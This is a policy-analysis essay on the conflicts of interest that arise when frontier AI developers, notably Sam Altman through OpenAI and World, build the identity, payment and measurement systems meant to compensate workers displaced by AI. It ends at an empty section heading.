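# Conflicts of interest when AI developers build the systems that compensate for lost jobs

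## The five jobs of a redistribution system and who is building them

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Some of their leaders expect large-scale displacement, meaning that many workers will lose jobs or pay because AI does their work. Several of them also propose ways to make up the loss, including regular cash payments, publicly owned investment funds and pledges to share profits. One of them, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, has helped build part of a redistribution system. He co-founded World, an identity and payment network called Worldcoin until October 2024, and chairs Tools for Humanity, the private company that develops it. World scans people's irises to check that each person enrols only once, and in some countries it gives them a crypto token for enrolling.

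The same people are developing AI and building the systems that compensate for lost jobs. Whether this matters depends on what a conflict of interest is and which parts of the redistribution system they would control.

### Having a conflict and acting on it

The usual definition of a conflict of interest comes from medical ethics. *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (Thompson, 1993) defines it as a set of conditions in which a secondary interest tends to have undue influence on judgments about a primary one. The primary interest is the duty that comes with a role, such as a doctor's duty to the patient or a researcher's duty to report valid results. The secondary interest is something the person stands to gain, typically money.

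In 2009, a National Academies committee on conflicts in medicine took up this scheme. Its *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* defines a conflict as a set of circumstances that creates a risk of undue influence, whether or not anyone gives way to it. Identifying a conflict is therefore a judgment about the situation and leaves open whether the person in it has done anything wrong. The committee regarded most secondary interests as legitimate, even desirable, within limits. It counted recognition, professional advancement and favours to friends among these interests, and explained that rules focus on money mainly because money is easier to measure.

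People with a conflict of interest often ask to be judged by their record or by the decisions themselves. The committee argued that outsiders can rarely establish motives, and that a serious attempt would be intrusive. It also argued that most people affected by a decision can't judge its quality, and that those who can may only be able to do so after the damage is done. Rules on conflicts also exist partly to sustain public confidence, and a sound decision may not earn that confidence if the person making it has an obvious stake in the outcome.

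According to Benzinga's *Sam Altman Builds AI Trust Problems and Solutions at Once* (2026), Trevor Traina, the chief business officer of Tools for Humanity, called Altman's two roles "the absolute opposite" of a conflict. Traina argued that Altman foresaw the trouble AI would cause over identity and helped develop an answer that any company can use, because World is an open protocol. Irina Raicu, who directs the Internet Ethics program at Santa Clara University, replied that one person's key role in both problem and solution "is going to make people distrust the solution". Traina's first point is about motive, so it cannot settle whether a conflict exists under the committee's definition. His second is stronger, because rivals' access to a protocol affects how much its maker can gain from it. Raicu's point is about public trust, and it would hold even if every decision at World were impeccable.

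The definition has a gap when applied to AI companies instead of doctors. A doctor has a primary duty to the patient, but nobody has entrusted a company that sells a chatbot with the welfare of the translators or clerks whose work the chatbot takes over. The company owes its customers the ordinary duties of a seller. It acquires something like a primary duty to the displaced workers only when it starts making decisions on their behalf, and those decisions depend on which of the five jobs it takes on.

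### The five jobs

A redistribution system is the whole arrangement that gets money from those who gain by AI to those who lose, or to everybody. Take a translator whose agency closes after its clients switch to an AI model. Before she receives anything, someone has to do each of the following:

1. Measure losses: find out how many people AI has displaced, how much they lost, and whether AI or something else (a recession, say) was the cause.
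2. Raise money, through taxes, a share of profits, or the returns on a fund.
3. Identify recipients: establish that she exists, that she qualifies, and that she is not already drawing the same payment under another name.
4. Pay her, in some currency and through some account.
5. Set the rules and hear appeals: decide how much she gets and when payments stop, and listen to her if one of the other four jobs went wrong.

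How much each job matters depends on the design of the scheme. If only displaced workers qualify, measurement matters a great deal because it determines who is eligible. If everyone qualifies, nobody needs to trace the translator's loss to a particular model, but the size of the payment will still depend on somebody's estimate of the damage.

No frontier developer does all five jobs today, and no complete system of this kind exists. Proposals for the money side include OpenAI's 2026 plan for a public wealth fund, a publicly owned investment fund whose returns would go to citizens. World has working versions of the third and fourth jobs, enrolling people and distributing tokens through an app. For the fifth job, a Cayman Islands body called the World Foundation oversees the expansion of World's network, as The Paypers reported in July 2026, while Tools for Humanity operates the network. National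 regulators have also imposed rules on World, sometimes ordering it to stop.

### Paying every person once

World began with identity because its founders had in mind a universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to every person with no test of need or work. Ordinary welfare offices spend much of their effort on those two tests. Dropping them is a large part of a UBI's appeal, but the system then relies heavily on the one remaining check, which is whether a person has already claimed.

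If a fund divides a fixed sum *B* equally among *N* accounts belonging to separate real people and *F* false accounts, each account receives *B*/(*N* + *F*), and a fraction *F*/(*N* + *F*) of the money goes to false accounts. With a million people, no false accounts and a billion dollars a month, each person gets $1,000 a month. Adding 100,000 false accounts cuts the payment to about $909, while someone with one genuine account and five false ones collects around $5,450. If the fund instead promises a fixed amount per account, recipients lose nothing at first, and whoever finances the fund covers the cost of the fraud.

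Computer scientists call this the Sybil problem, after the woman with multiple personalities in a 1973 book. It affects any system that gives each account something, such as a vote or a free trial. Regular income makes it worse. An account that yields $1,000 a month is worth $12,000 in its first year, so a forger can afford to spend thousands creating one. A check that costs a few dollars to defeat would therefore not protect a UBI, though it might be enough for a free trial.

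A government with a good population register can handle much of this with documents it already holds. No such register exists for a worldwide payment, and AI makes faces and documents easier to fake. This is why there is interest in proof of personhood, which is evidence that an account belongs to a real human who holds no other account in the same system. This is the best part of the case for World, because anyone who wants to pay everybody on Earth has to solve the problem somehow, and most governments have shown little interest in solving it for people outside their borders.

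A uniqueness check can also wrongly reject a real person who has never enrolled. This is an annoyance on a social network, but under a UBI that person has no income until someone corrects the mistake. Whoever decides how strict the check should be therefore also decides, in effect, how many honest people go without income. A check at enrolment also cannot show who controls the account a year later, since people can sell accounts or hand them over under pressure.

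World is far from universal coverage. By early 2026, it had verified roughly 17 million people with its iris scanner, the Orb, according to Gizmodo. That is about 0.2% of the world's population, and World's stated goal is one billion people. People had to travel to one of 674 locations to be scanned, and only 32 of those were in the United States.

### What connects OpenAI and Tools for Humanity

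OpenAI and Tools for Humanity are separate companies, and neither is known to own shares in the other. Their main connection is Altman, who runs OpenAI and co-founded World with Alex Blania, the chief executive of Tools for Humanity. Some coverage overstates Altman's role by calling him World's chief executive. In November 2023 a source told Fortune (2023) that he had no "day-to-day role" there, though he remained involved.

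Altman holds no direct equity in OpenAI. *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second* (Dina, 2026) summarises an interview in which he confirmed this and mentioned only a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure" through an old investment by Y Combinator, the start-up accelerator he once led. He now thinks that going without shares was a mistake, because people find it suspicious. Asked whether he does the job for power, he said that "would be closer to true", then talked about interesting work and leaving a mark. Under the National Academies' definition, these motives also count as secondary interests, though they are harder to quantify.

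Tools for Humanity has published no comparable figure for his stake in the company. When the WLD token launched in July 2023, its white paper reserved 9.8% of the eventual supply for the initial development team and 13.5% for investors, according to Fortune, but Altman's own holding can't be worked out from those shares. If he owns a substantial part of Tools for Humanity or its token, his financial conflict is greatest when he makes decisions for OpenAI that could benefit World. Critics more often worry that he might run World for OpenAI's benefit, but he owns so little of OpenAI that his reward for doing so would have to come mostly through influence and reputation.

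In January 2026 OpenAI joined the first funding round of Merge Labs, a company that develops brain-computer interfaces. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) lists Blania among the co-founders, along with Altman "in a personal capacity", and says OpenAI will collaborate with the company on AI models for the research. *OpenAI Invests in Sam Altman's Brain Computer Interface Startup Merge Labs*, by Bellan, cites a source who confirmed that OpenAI was the largest investor in the $250 million round, which valued the start-up at $850 million. The investment gives OpenAI no share of World, but it puts OpenAI's money into a private venture of its own chief executive and the man who runs Tools for Humanity.

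A commercial link between OpenAI and World would matter more, but so far the evidence for one is thin. Later that month Forbes reported that a team of fewer than ten people at OpenAI was working on a social network for real humans only. According to The News, which carried the story, the team had considered using Apple's Face ID or World's Orb to verify that users were human. Biometric Update's *World token surges but biometric social media network is mostly more noise* noted that the price of WLD jumped by 27% that week even though nobody had confirmed a collaboration. In November 2023, the token had lost almost 10% on the news that OpenAI's board had fired Altman, then gained almost 40% as the board considered taking him back. Traders evidently see the two ventures as linked, so anyone who holds WLD can profit from news about OpenAI even if the two companies have no contract.

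A court exhibit suggests that OpenAI had no contract with Tools for Humanity, at least until recently. In May 2026, during the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk's lawyer showed a list of Altman's holdings in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI, worth more than $2 billion in total at the end of 2025. Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026) names the companies, which include the fusion company Helion and the payments company Stripe but not Tools for Humanity. A lawyer trying to show self-dealing would have had good reason to include it. Still, the list covered only past business, and OpenAI could sign an agreement with World at any time.

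OpenAI's dealings with Helion give some idea of how it might handle such an agreement. Altman testified that in late 2022 he asked OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion and vouched for it as a good deal. He said he recused himself from the 2024 agreement between the two companies. Pressed on what recusal meant, he said it covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms", according to GeekWire. That leaves out the earlier choice of which partner to bring to the board. For the social network, that would be the choice between Face ID and the Orb. Altman left Helion's board in March 2026 as the companies explored a larger deal.

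OpenAI reportedly has an audit committee that reviews such conflicts, but it has disclosed little about how the committee works. The House Oversight Committee (2026) asked the company in May for a briefing on the audit committee and for every conflict-of-interest policy since 2015. Altman rejects Musk's accusations of self-dealing.

### From shared wealth to "proof of human"

World's founders originally planned identity verification as a way to make UBI payments possible, and only later sold it as protection against bots. When Altman and Max Novendstern wrote to Blania in October 2019 to recruit him, they described an international financial and identity network that would incorporate UBI.

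In May 2023, just after Tools for Humanity raised $115 million, Blania presented the two aims together. He told Fortune that people would need to prove they were human while keeping their privacy, and that this would help ensure "everyone can realize the financial benefits that A.I. is poised to deliver". Two months later, in the letter that launched the token, he and Altman wrote that the project could eventually show a path to "AI-funded UBI". The wording was cautious, and they did not say which AI company would fund it or how much anyone would receive.

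Since then the identity check has become the project's product. The project dropped "coin" from its name in 2024, and in 2025 it brought in partners such as the gaming company Razer and Tinder's owner, Match Group, which want to keep bots away from their users. In July 2026 the World Foundation raised $52.5 million by selling tokens. The money is meant to bring World ID, the credential people receive after a scan, to organisations, consumers and AI agents, according to PYMNTS's *World Foundation Raises $52 Million as AI Drives Demand for ID Solutions* (2026). The420.in's *Sam Altman's World Launches AI Identity Tool to Fight Deepfake Banking Fraud* (2026) reports that three months later Blania presented tools that help banks detect deepfakes and impersonation.

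World now says only that discussions of UBI inspired its practice of giving tokens to new users, which doesn't commit it to providing anyone with an income. Its shift in emphasis from UBI to verification may reflect demand, since banks and dating apps will pay today to check that a user is human, and nobody is yet offering to fund a global income. But a network that sells verification has to satisfy the businesses that buy it, whereas one built to hand out money is accountable, at least in principle, to the people who receive it. If a government or an AI company later wanted to pay a UBI through World, it would be using a system developed around other needs.

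Other frontier developers have only made proposals. Anthropic has published policy options that include taxes on AI use and national wealth funds with stakes in AI, and governments would collect and pay out the money. Musk, who founded xAI, predicts a "universal high income" but has not said who would pay it or how.

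## How a stake on both sides changes a developer's incentives

Someone who owns part of both an AI company and an identity network may gain or lose when AI displaces a worker, depending on who pays the compensation. The model below illustrates this with invented numbers that don't represent any real company.

### What one more displaced worker is worth

Suppose a person owns a share *a* of an AI company. Each displaced worker receives a transfer *t*, and the law makes the company pay a fraction *s* of it, while taxpayers cover the rest. The same person has a stake in the network that enrols these workers and pays them, and gains *v* for each one who joins. If the company's AI displaces one more worker, the company pays *s·t* and the person's share of that bill is *a·s·t*. Apart from AI profits, the person's payoff therefore changes by

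*v* − *a·s·t*

Suppose *a* is 10%, *t* is $12,000 (a year at $1,000 a month) and *v* is $20. If the company must pay 5% of the transfer, it pays $600, of which the person bears $60. The person then has a net loss of $40, so the duty to pay still restrains displacement, though less than it would without the network. If the company must pay only 1%, the person bears $12 and has a net gain of $8, which is a small reward for displacement. The net result changes sign when the company's share, *s*, equals *v*/(*a·t*), which is about 1.7% here.

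| Share of the AI company (*a*) | Company pays 5% | Company pays 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −$40 | +$8 |
| 1% | +$14 | +$18.80 |
| 0% | +$20 | +$20 |

Someone who owns almost none of the AI company keeps nearly all of the $20, whatever the law requires. Altman comes closest to this, since he has no direct equity in OpenAI. A heavy duty to pay would hurt OpenAI's shareholders, who could pressure him, but it would cost him little as an owner.

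These sums are small compared with what AI might earn. If automating a job brings the company $3,000, a 10% owner's share is $300, and neither −$40 nor +$8 will change the decision. The stake in the network matters when a decision is close, or when the person owns little of the company. If a product earns $100 for each worker it displaces and costs the company $600 in compensation, the company loses $500 per worker. A 1% owner bears $5 of that loss but gains $20 from the network, so they want to launch a product that the other shareholders should reject.

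A negative result also creates a problem. Once the worker in the first example has lost her job, enrolling her costs the owner $40, and turning her away costs nothing. If the owner also influences how strict the identity check is, the same duty to pay that discouraged displacement gives the owner a reason to wrongly reject workers. Raising *s* strengthens that incentive, so a duty to pay works best when somebody else decides who qualifies.

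The real size of *v* is hard to estimate. According to TIME's *The Orb Will See You Now*, in May 2025 all WLD tokens were worth around $12 billion on paper and 12 million people had verified, or $1,000 per verified person. If the total value grew in proportion to the number of users, someone holding 2% of the tokens would gain $20 from each new user. That assumption is doubtful, because most of the tokens were not in circulation and the price had swung wildly. Tools for Humanity could also charge fees to platforms that use World ID. TIME listed Altman and Blania among the backers and staff who share a quarter of the tokens.

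The model leaves out several things, and some of them would weaken the conflict:

- Many displaced workers would have joined the network anyway, especially if it paid a UBI. If only one in ten joins because of losing a job, *v* falls to $2, and even a 1% duty leaves the owner $10 worse off.
- Payments may last for years. Five years of transfers at 1% cost the owner $60, the same as one year at 5%.
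- Workers displaced by a rival's AI may join as well. The owner then gains $20 and pays nothing.
- No single owner decides how many jobs disappear. Customers and competitors have a large say.
- The AI company can raise *v* in ways that have nothing to do with jobs, such as publicity. OpenAI's forum, for instance, gave its last in-person event of 2023 to a talk about Worldcoin by Blania and OpenAI's head of policy research, Miles Brundage.

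No frontier developer currently has to pay anything per displaced worker, so *s* is zero. World doesn't pay people for losing their jobs either, so the link between displacement and *v* is still mostly hypothetical. The model's restraint on developers requires a law or a binding contract, but the reward can arise without either if the network grows as more people need it.

### Voluntary schemes that forestall stricter law

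The model treats *s* as fixed, but companies can influence it. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000), a paper on pollution, explains how a company might do so by being generous. Citizens who want a law have to organise and lobby for it, so they will only bother if they would gain more from the law than the campaign costs. A company can therefore prevent the campaign by giving them part of what they want in advance. Like the usual ways of deterring a rival, this makes a fight less rewarding, but it does so by making the company's opponents better off.

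Suppose a law would give each displaced worker $1,000, and winning it would cost each of them $300 in time and money. Workers who campaign would end up with $700 each. If the company volunteers $701, the law would add only $299, which is less than the campaign would cost. The workers are a dollar better off than if they had fought, and the company saves $299 on each of them, so neither side loses. But if campaigning costs $900, an offer of $101 is enough to prevent it. Displaced workers are scattered across occupations and countries, and many will be short of money, so their campaigns are likely to be expensive and small offers are likely to be enough to prevent them.

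Maxwell and colleagues tested the theory on releases of toxic chemicals. They used growing membership of conservation groups as a sign that regulation was becoming more likely, and found that firms then cut their releases. This is good evidence that companies respond to the threat of a law, but weaker evidence that their restraint keeps laws from passing, which is much harder to observe. An AI company's promise of future money also differs from a factory's emissions cut, because neighbours benefit from cleaner air at once, while a pledge can calm a campaign years before anyone has to pay.

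The alternative to a voluntary scheme isn't always a good law. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) considers programmes in which a government offers firms publicity and modest technical help for meeting environmental goals. Earlier work had treated these programmes as a cheap way to pre-empt clumsy regulation. In Lyon's model, they may instead be weak tools that governments use when political opposition has made a tax impossible. A weak scheme may then be better than nothing, but the companies offering it deserve less credit if they also helped to defeat the tax.

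Self-interest can also lead a company to want stricter laws. Innes and Sam (2008) list several motives for voluntary pollution cuts besides deterring lobbyists, including fewer inspections, protection from boycotts and tighter standards that raise rivals' costs. A developer with its own identity network might welcome a law requiring every AI company to pay compensation through verified accounts, since its rivals would become its customers.

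AI companies face political pressure. Wright (2026), in *America First*, linked Altman's proposal of a 5% stake for the US government to OpenAI's efforts to win over a wary public. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had promised money to a political group that campaigns against candidates who favour stricter AI rules, though Yildirim (2026) writes in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* that he is now withdrawing his support. Offering a share of the gains while resisting regulation is what the theory predicts, but a company that sincerely favoured sharing wealth and disliked the proposed rules would do the same.

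### What a contract cannot specify

A government could leave the developer's network in private hands and control it by contract. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) examines when this works. It assumes that no contract can describe everything the buyer wants. The person running the service can look for ways to cut costs, which usually lower quality somewhat, or to improve quality, and neither breaches the contract.

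A private contractor can cut costs without permission and keep the whole saving. To get paid for better quality, he must renegotiate with the government, and in the model they split the gain equally. A public employee needs permission for either kind of change and receives at most half of the gain, or less if the government could replace him and still use his idea. The contractor therefore tries harder than the employee to improve the service, but he also tries too hard to cut costs, because other people bear the loss of quality.

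Suppose a company that checks identities for a fixed fee could save $10 per recipient by closing the offices where people dispute a rejection. If delays and missed payments cost each recipient $8, the closure produces a net gain of only $2 per recipient, but the company would spend up to $10 per recipient to find a way to do it. Hart and colleagues assume that savings always exceed the harm, but acknowledge that real contractors may do worse. This company, for example, would still close the offices if each recipient lost $15.

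They concluded that private firms should collect garbage, because shoddy collection does little damage, and make weapons, because the buyer can specify how a weapon must perform and innovation matters a great deal. They found the case for public provision reasonably persuasive for prisons and very strong for foreign policy. By these criteria, sending out payments in a redistribution system looks safe to contract out, since it is easy to check whether a payment arrived on the right day. Identifying recipients is harder to judge. Innovation is valuable there and a government can test error rates, but a contractor might neglect people who are expensive to enrol, such as those whose eyes don't scan well. Appeals are more like prisons, because people can't take their case elsewhere and much depends on how staff treat them.

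Enforcement may fail even where the contract is clear. Hart and colleagues describe a private immigration detention centre in Elizabeth, New Jersey, where the operator told its guards not to share information with on-site government officials. Several months before a riot there, the operator also encouraged the immigration agency to reassign an officer who had complained. This is a single case, and public agencies have faults too. *Soft Budget Constraints and the Property Rights Theory of Ownership* traces public managers' weak incentives to a lack of control and to budgets that governments tend to top up, and disputes the assumption that these managers are simply easier to replace.

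An AI developer that both checks claims and helps to pay them would also have an interest that an ordinary contractor lacks, because it can save money by rejecting claims from workers its own products displaced. A prison company, by comparison, wants to spend less on each prisoner, but it did not cause the prisoners' crimes.

### Lock-in

Lock-in means that users stay in a system on bad terms because leaving is too hard. Identity networks are prone to it because of network effects: each new member makes the network more useful to the others. As more people hold an ID, more websites accept it, which gives other people a reason to get it. TIME reports that Altman told Blania in 2019 that scale was essential to a crypto network's value. He got the idea of paying people to join from PayPal, which spent less than $10 million building its app and about $70 million on referral bonuses.

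Growth can eventually make membership hard to refuse. Birchall (2026) suggests in *How to save the internet* that opting out may become difficult in some parts of the digital economy. Traina told her that companies would soon require verified identities for internal communications and even for entering buildings. World is still far too small to impose such requirements on anyone.

People would find it much harder to leave a network that provides a regular income than to leave a dating app. Someone who receives $1,000 a month through a network will accept a $50 monthly fee, or intrusive new terms, if leaving means losing the other $950. The government would also find it hard to leave. If re-enrolling the population elsewhere would cost $2 billion, the operator could raise its price by nearly that much before replacing it made sense. Hart and colleagues call this kind of pressure hold-up, and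 it is worst where the buyer often needs to change what it has ordered, as a government would because payment rules change often.

Competition does not easily solve this problem. A uniqueness check finds duplicates only within its own register, so if two networks pay out of the same fund, a person can enrol in both and collect twice. To prevent this, the networks must compare their records or share one register, and whoever controls the comparison has much of the power of a monopolist. Nick Pickles, the chief policy officer of Tools for Humanity, said in *How Humans Take Back the Internet From AI Bots* (2026) that the company does not expect to be the only one offering a solution. That is plausible for websites that want to keep bots out, but a fund that pays each person once needs something closer to a single list.

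The company has responded with a plan to give up control. The technology is largely open source, and Altman told TIME that it would be bad "if an early crew had a lot of control". Under the plan, other companies could build their own apps and Orbs, and users would eventually govern the network. This would weaken lock-in considerably if it happened, but Tools for Humanity still operates the network. When Schwartz (2023) reported the plan in *The Sam Altman–backed crypto project Worldcoin announces plans for decentralization*, Blania gave no timeline, and Tools for Humanity was the only maker of Orbs. Two of the three directors of the foundation meant to oversee the project had been early employees of the company.

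### Selling both the problem and the remedy

Since soon after the token's launch, critics have accused Altman of profiting from both sides. In 2023 an opinion piece in Vulcan Post described Worldcoin as largely a solution to a problem that companies like OpenAI had created, though the writer thought this could be acceptable if the net effect was good. Birchall said more bluntly that the firms that created the disease "are now selling the cure". She pointed out that a new OpenAI image generator, far more convincing than earlier ones, had probably enlarged the market for verification. Her complaint is about fakes and bots, but it would also apply to lost jobs if World ever pays displaced workers.

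One defence of holding both stakes is that whoever builds a technology is often the first to see what it will do, and may be the best placed to prepare for it. Altman and Blania started World in 2019, three years before ChatGPT, when by Blania's account most people, including investors, told them they were stupid or crazy. Waiting for a founder with no connection to AI might have lost those years. Altman's stake in World also probably has little effect on how fast AI advances, because several other companies are racing to build the same systems. If AI will displace workers anyway, a founder who prepares a remedy does more good than one who doesn't.

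A duty to pay can also improve a developer's decisions. An AI company that pays part of displaced workers' compensation has to count their losses as a cost, which it could ignore if it owed them nothing. This is the −$40 case in the model. Removing AI companies from the system altogether to avoid any conflict of interest would also remove this restraint.

If developers with a stake on both sides don't build these systems, nobody else may. Divya Siddarth, founder of the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project, told TIME that World ID has problems but that "something in this direction is necessary". Such systems are expensive, and World might not exist without a stake for its backers. The Orb cost about $50 million to design, and by May 2025 the project had raised $244 million from investors attracted mainly by the token's potential gains.

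Traina told Benzinga in April 2026 that there is no conflict, citing Altman's foresight and World's openness. Benzinga published his comments in August, together with Raicu's warning about public trust. Traina also said that proving one is human could become "a basic human right". In a separate interview with Birchall, he said that identity infrastructure should not belong exclusively to governments or large technology companies. Raicu also recalled earlier suspicions that Worldcoin's cryptocurrency was helping it amass biometric data, and warned that collecting such data worldwide could clash with countries' efforts to keep control of their own data.

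Traina argues well for building the network, but less well for denying the conflict. Foresight is a reason for Altman to warn people, fund research or start a project, and he could do all three without keeping a financial interest in how many people enrol. The need to attract investors is a better reason for that interest, but it applies mainly while the network is being built. Altman told TIME he assumed that most token holders would already have started selling, and that they would have done so too early. If he sold or gave away his own stake in World, *v* would fall close to zero for him, and the network could still benefit from his foresight.

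## Who measures job losses and tests the remedies

A company can be made to compensate displaced workers only if somebody counts them, and nobody has a reliable count. Government surveys show who is out of work but not whether AI was the cause. Frontier developers, unlike government statisticians, have records of the work people hand over to AI. A compensation scheme would probably need those records, and would have to get them from companies that might have to pay part of the compensation.

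### What Anthropic and OpenAI measure

For its Economic Index, Anthropic samples conversations with its model, Claude, and matches them to tasks in a US Labor Department database covering around 800 occupations. Anthropic (2026) produces further measures by asking Claude questions about anonymised transcripts, such as whether the user was working and how much the user left to Claude. In a March 2026 paper, Anthropic combined its usage data with estimates of what AI could do in theory. The resulting measure, observed exposure, is roughly the share of an occupation's tasks that people already do with Claude.

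OpenAI's method relies more on a model's judgment. *The AI jobs transition framework* (Richmond, 2026) sorts 921 US occupations by three questions: whether AI can do much of the work, whether a person is still essential to it, and whether lower prices would raise demand enough to keep people employed. Richmond used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to answer the second and third. For the third, the model estimated how much more customers would buy over two or three years if the price fell by 10%. Richmond then compared the categories with OpenAI's private data on ChatGPT use. The framework puts 18% of jobs at high risk of automation and 24% in occupations that will reorganise. Another 12% could grow and 46% face less immediate change, though none of these shares is a forecast of job losses.

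Outsiders can check some of this. GPT-5.4's estimates for teachers imply that a 10% price cut would raise demand by 3% to 4.5%, while the study of Wisconsin teachers that Richmond cites implies about 7%. Richmond calls the model's estimates largely consistent with the literature, which is generous in this case. The lower estimates don't make OpenAI look better, though, because a rise in productivity eliminates more jobs when demand responds less to price.

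The usage data are harder to audit. OpenAI released figures on 165 work activities in nearly 100 countries with *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (2026). Economists can match these to other statistics, but they get only the labels that automated classifiers gave to messages, not the messages. OpenAI kept the raw text from its own researchers too, so privacy is a genuine reason for withholding it, but without it outsiders can't test whether the labels are right. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers only accounts that individuals generally manage. A firm replacing its call centre would more likely use a business account, and OpenAI reports on organisations separately.

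The measures also change as the products do. Anthropic (2026) revised its methods in June because people were increasingly giving Claude long tasks to do alone, which chat transcripts no longer captured well. The revision was sensible, but such changes would be awkward if the index determined who received compensation.

### Few layoffs, less hiring

So far neither company has found much unemployment caused by AI. In July 2026 Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote that unemployment had not worsened among workers whose tasks Claude often automates, compared with other workers. He did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year. In *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why*, Lichtenberg (2026) contrasted this with warnings from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In May 2025 Amodei said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs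 and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. In June 2026 he called for wage insurance and UBI.

McCrory has contradicted his chief executive in public, which suggests that he has some independence. It is hard to say which message suits Anthropic better, because AI's ability to replace labour is part of why businesses buy it but may also lead legislators to tax it. McCrory's finding is more credible because others agree with it. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that Yale's Budget Lab, which sells no AI, found no clear effect on employment in October. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) notes that since early 2024 unemployment has risen more in some less exposed occupations than in those at greatest risk. OpenAI adds that this doesn't prove AI has had no effect, because the first signs may appear in hiring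 or wages.

Anthropic's March paper found tentative evidence that workers aged 22 to 25 were being hired more slowly into exposed occupations, according to TechInformed. Anthropic soon corrected a chart in that paper that had swapped the labels of the most exposed and unexposed groups. In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), published in November, people at 58 companies that use Claude described few layoffs but reduced hiring. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that junior posts had become a smaller share of the company's technical hiring, and that AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee.

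Wages may also be falling behind. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) used Anthropic's index to compare 321 occupations between 2015 and 2025. After 2023, real wage growth in highly exposed occupations declined by 6.7%, and by 10.7% in the lowest-paid quarter, with no detectable effect on employment. Edlich and Slok work for Apollo, an investment firm, and their paper shows that outsiders can use a developer's data to reach a less reassuring conclusion than the developer's own economists did.

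A scheme that counted layoffs would miss most of this, including graduates whom nobody hires and clerks whose pay stagnates. Surveys could fill part of the gap, but Anthropic's first one reached only Claude users, so it would have missed anyone who lost a job to Claude and stopped using it. Of about 9,700 respondents, 10% thought they were likely to lose their own job within a year, and over a third put a junior colleague's chance of losing theirs above 60%. About 30% of respondents worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of US workers, and only 12% were women.

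### Payments that start at a threshold

Compensation could start automatically once a published measure of displacement reached a set level, so workers would not have to wait for a legislature to act. OpenAI has called for early-warning systems for high-risk occupations. It argues that traditional statistics are often too slow and that governments should combine them with data on AI use. This is a good argument for using developers' data. But with a threshold, even a small change in the measure could determine whether compensation starts.

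Suppose payments begin when AI has displaced 5% of a workforce of 100 million. Every displaced worker then receives $12,000 a year, and AI companies cover 5% of the cost. If the true figure is 5.1%, the companies should owe about $3.06 billion a year, but if the published figure is 4.9%, they owe nothing. Under a scheme with no threshold, the same 0.2-point error would save them only $120 million, about 25 times less. With the threshold, the error would save them nothing if the true figure were 3%, because no payments would be due either way.

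A developer could also have reason to prefer a higher estimate of job losses. If taxpayers covered the whole cost and the developer's identity network enrolled the recipients, reaching the threshold could bring the network 5.1 million new members. At $20 each, they would be worth $102 million to the developer.

Whoever maintains the measure could shift the result without falsifying anything. They must decide whether an unfilled junior post counts as a lost job, whether to include business accounts, and how many months to average. Reasonable people could disagree about each choice, and any of them might move the result by 0.2 points. If payments rose gradually with the estimate, there would be less to gain from shading it, but the companies paying would still prefer a low number.

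### Research and advocacy at OpenAI

Developers also decide which of their findings to publish. In December 2025 Wired reported that Tom Cunningham, an economist at OpenAI, had left that September after concluding that it had become hard to publish high-quality research there. In a farewell message, he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. At least one other member of his team had left.

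Briefly's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* reports OpenAI's response that it had hired a chief economist and widened its research to cover AI's uses, benefits and effects on society. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had urged the company to act as a responsible leader and take agency for outcomes. The hiring doesn't answer Cunningham's complaint, because the chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, started in 2024, well before Cunningham left. Kwon's position is easier to defend, since a company that causes a problem should help solve it, but it also gives executives a reason to hold back research that offers no solution.

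Cunningham had first-hand knowledge of OpenAI's research. METR, the AI evaluation organisation where he now works, notes in *Tom Cunningham* that he co-authored research at OpenAI on how people use ChatGPT. But his message became public through unnamed sources, and one economist's frustration can't show how often OpenAI held findings back.

OpenAI has since published unwelcome results, but described them more mildly than the research did. Richmond's report says the 24% of jobs due to reorganise "may see declining employment". When OpenAI announced the framework, it said these jobs were likely to reorganise rather than disappear, and conceded only that some activities might need less labour. These jobs and the 18% at high risk make up 42% of jobs. The softer wording may just be simplification, but people who read only the announcement would probably worry less than those who read the report.

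### What sponsorship does to results

The best measurements of how a sponsor's interest affects research come from medicine. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) compared drug and device studies funded by manufacturers with studies funded by others. The manufacturer-funded studies were 27% more likely to find that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 out of 100 studies with other funding found that a drug worked, about 64 out of 100 manufacturer-funded studies would.

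Poor methods did not explain the difference. The industry studies did about as well on most standard checks and better on blinding (keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment), but their conclusions matched their results less often. Sponsors can also influence findings by choosing a weak treatment for comparison or leaving disappointing trials unpublished, and a reader who checks only the methods of a published trial may miss both.

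The 27% figure can't be applied to research on AI and jobs. A drug company wants its drug to work, whereas an AI developer may gain from either high or low estimates of displacement. The review could also compare many studies of similar products, while only OpenAI can study all of ChatGPT's logs. But the lesson about methods still applies, because a careful analysis of usage data may mislead if the company chose the question or withheld the paper that should have accompanied it. Cunningham complained about publication, and checking the methods of published work would not reveal that problem.

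### The OpenResearch cash study

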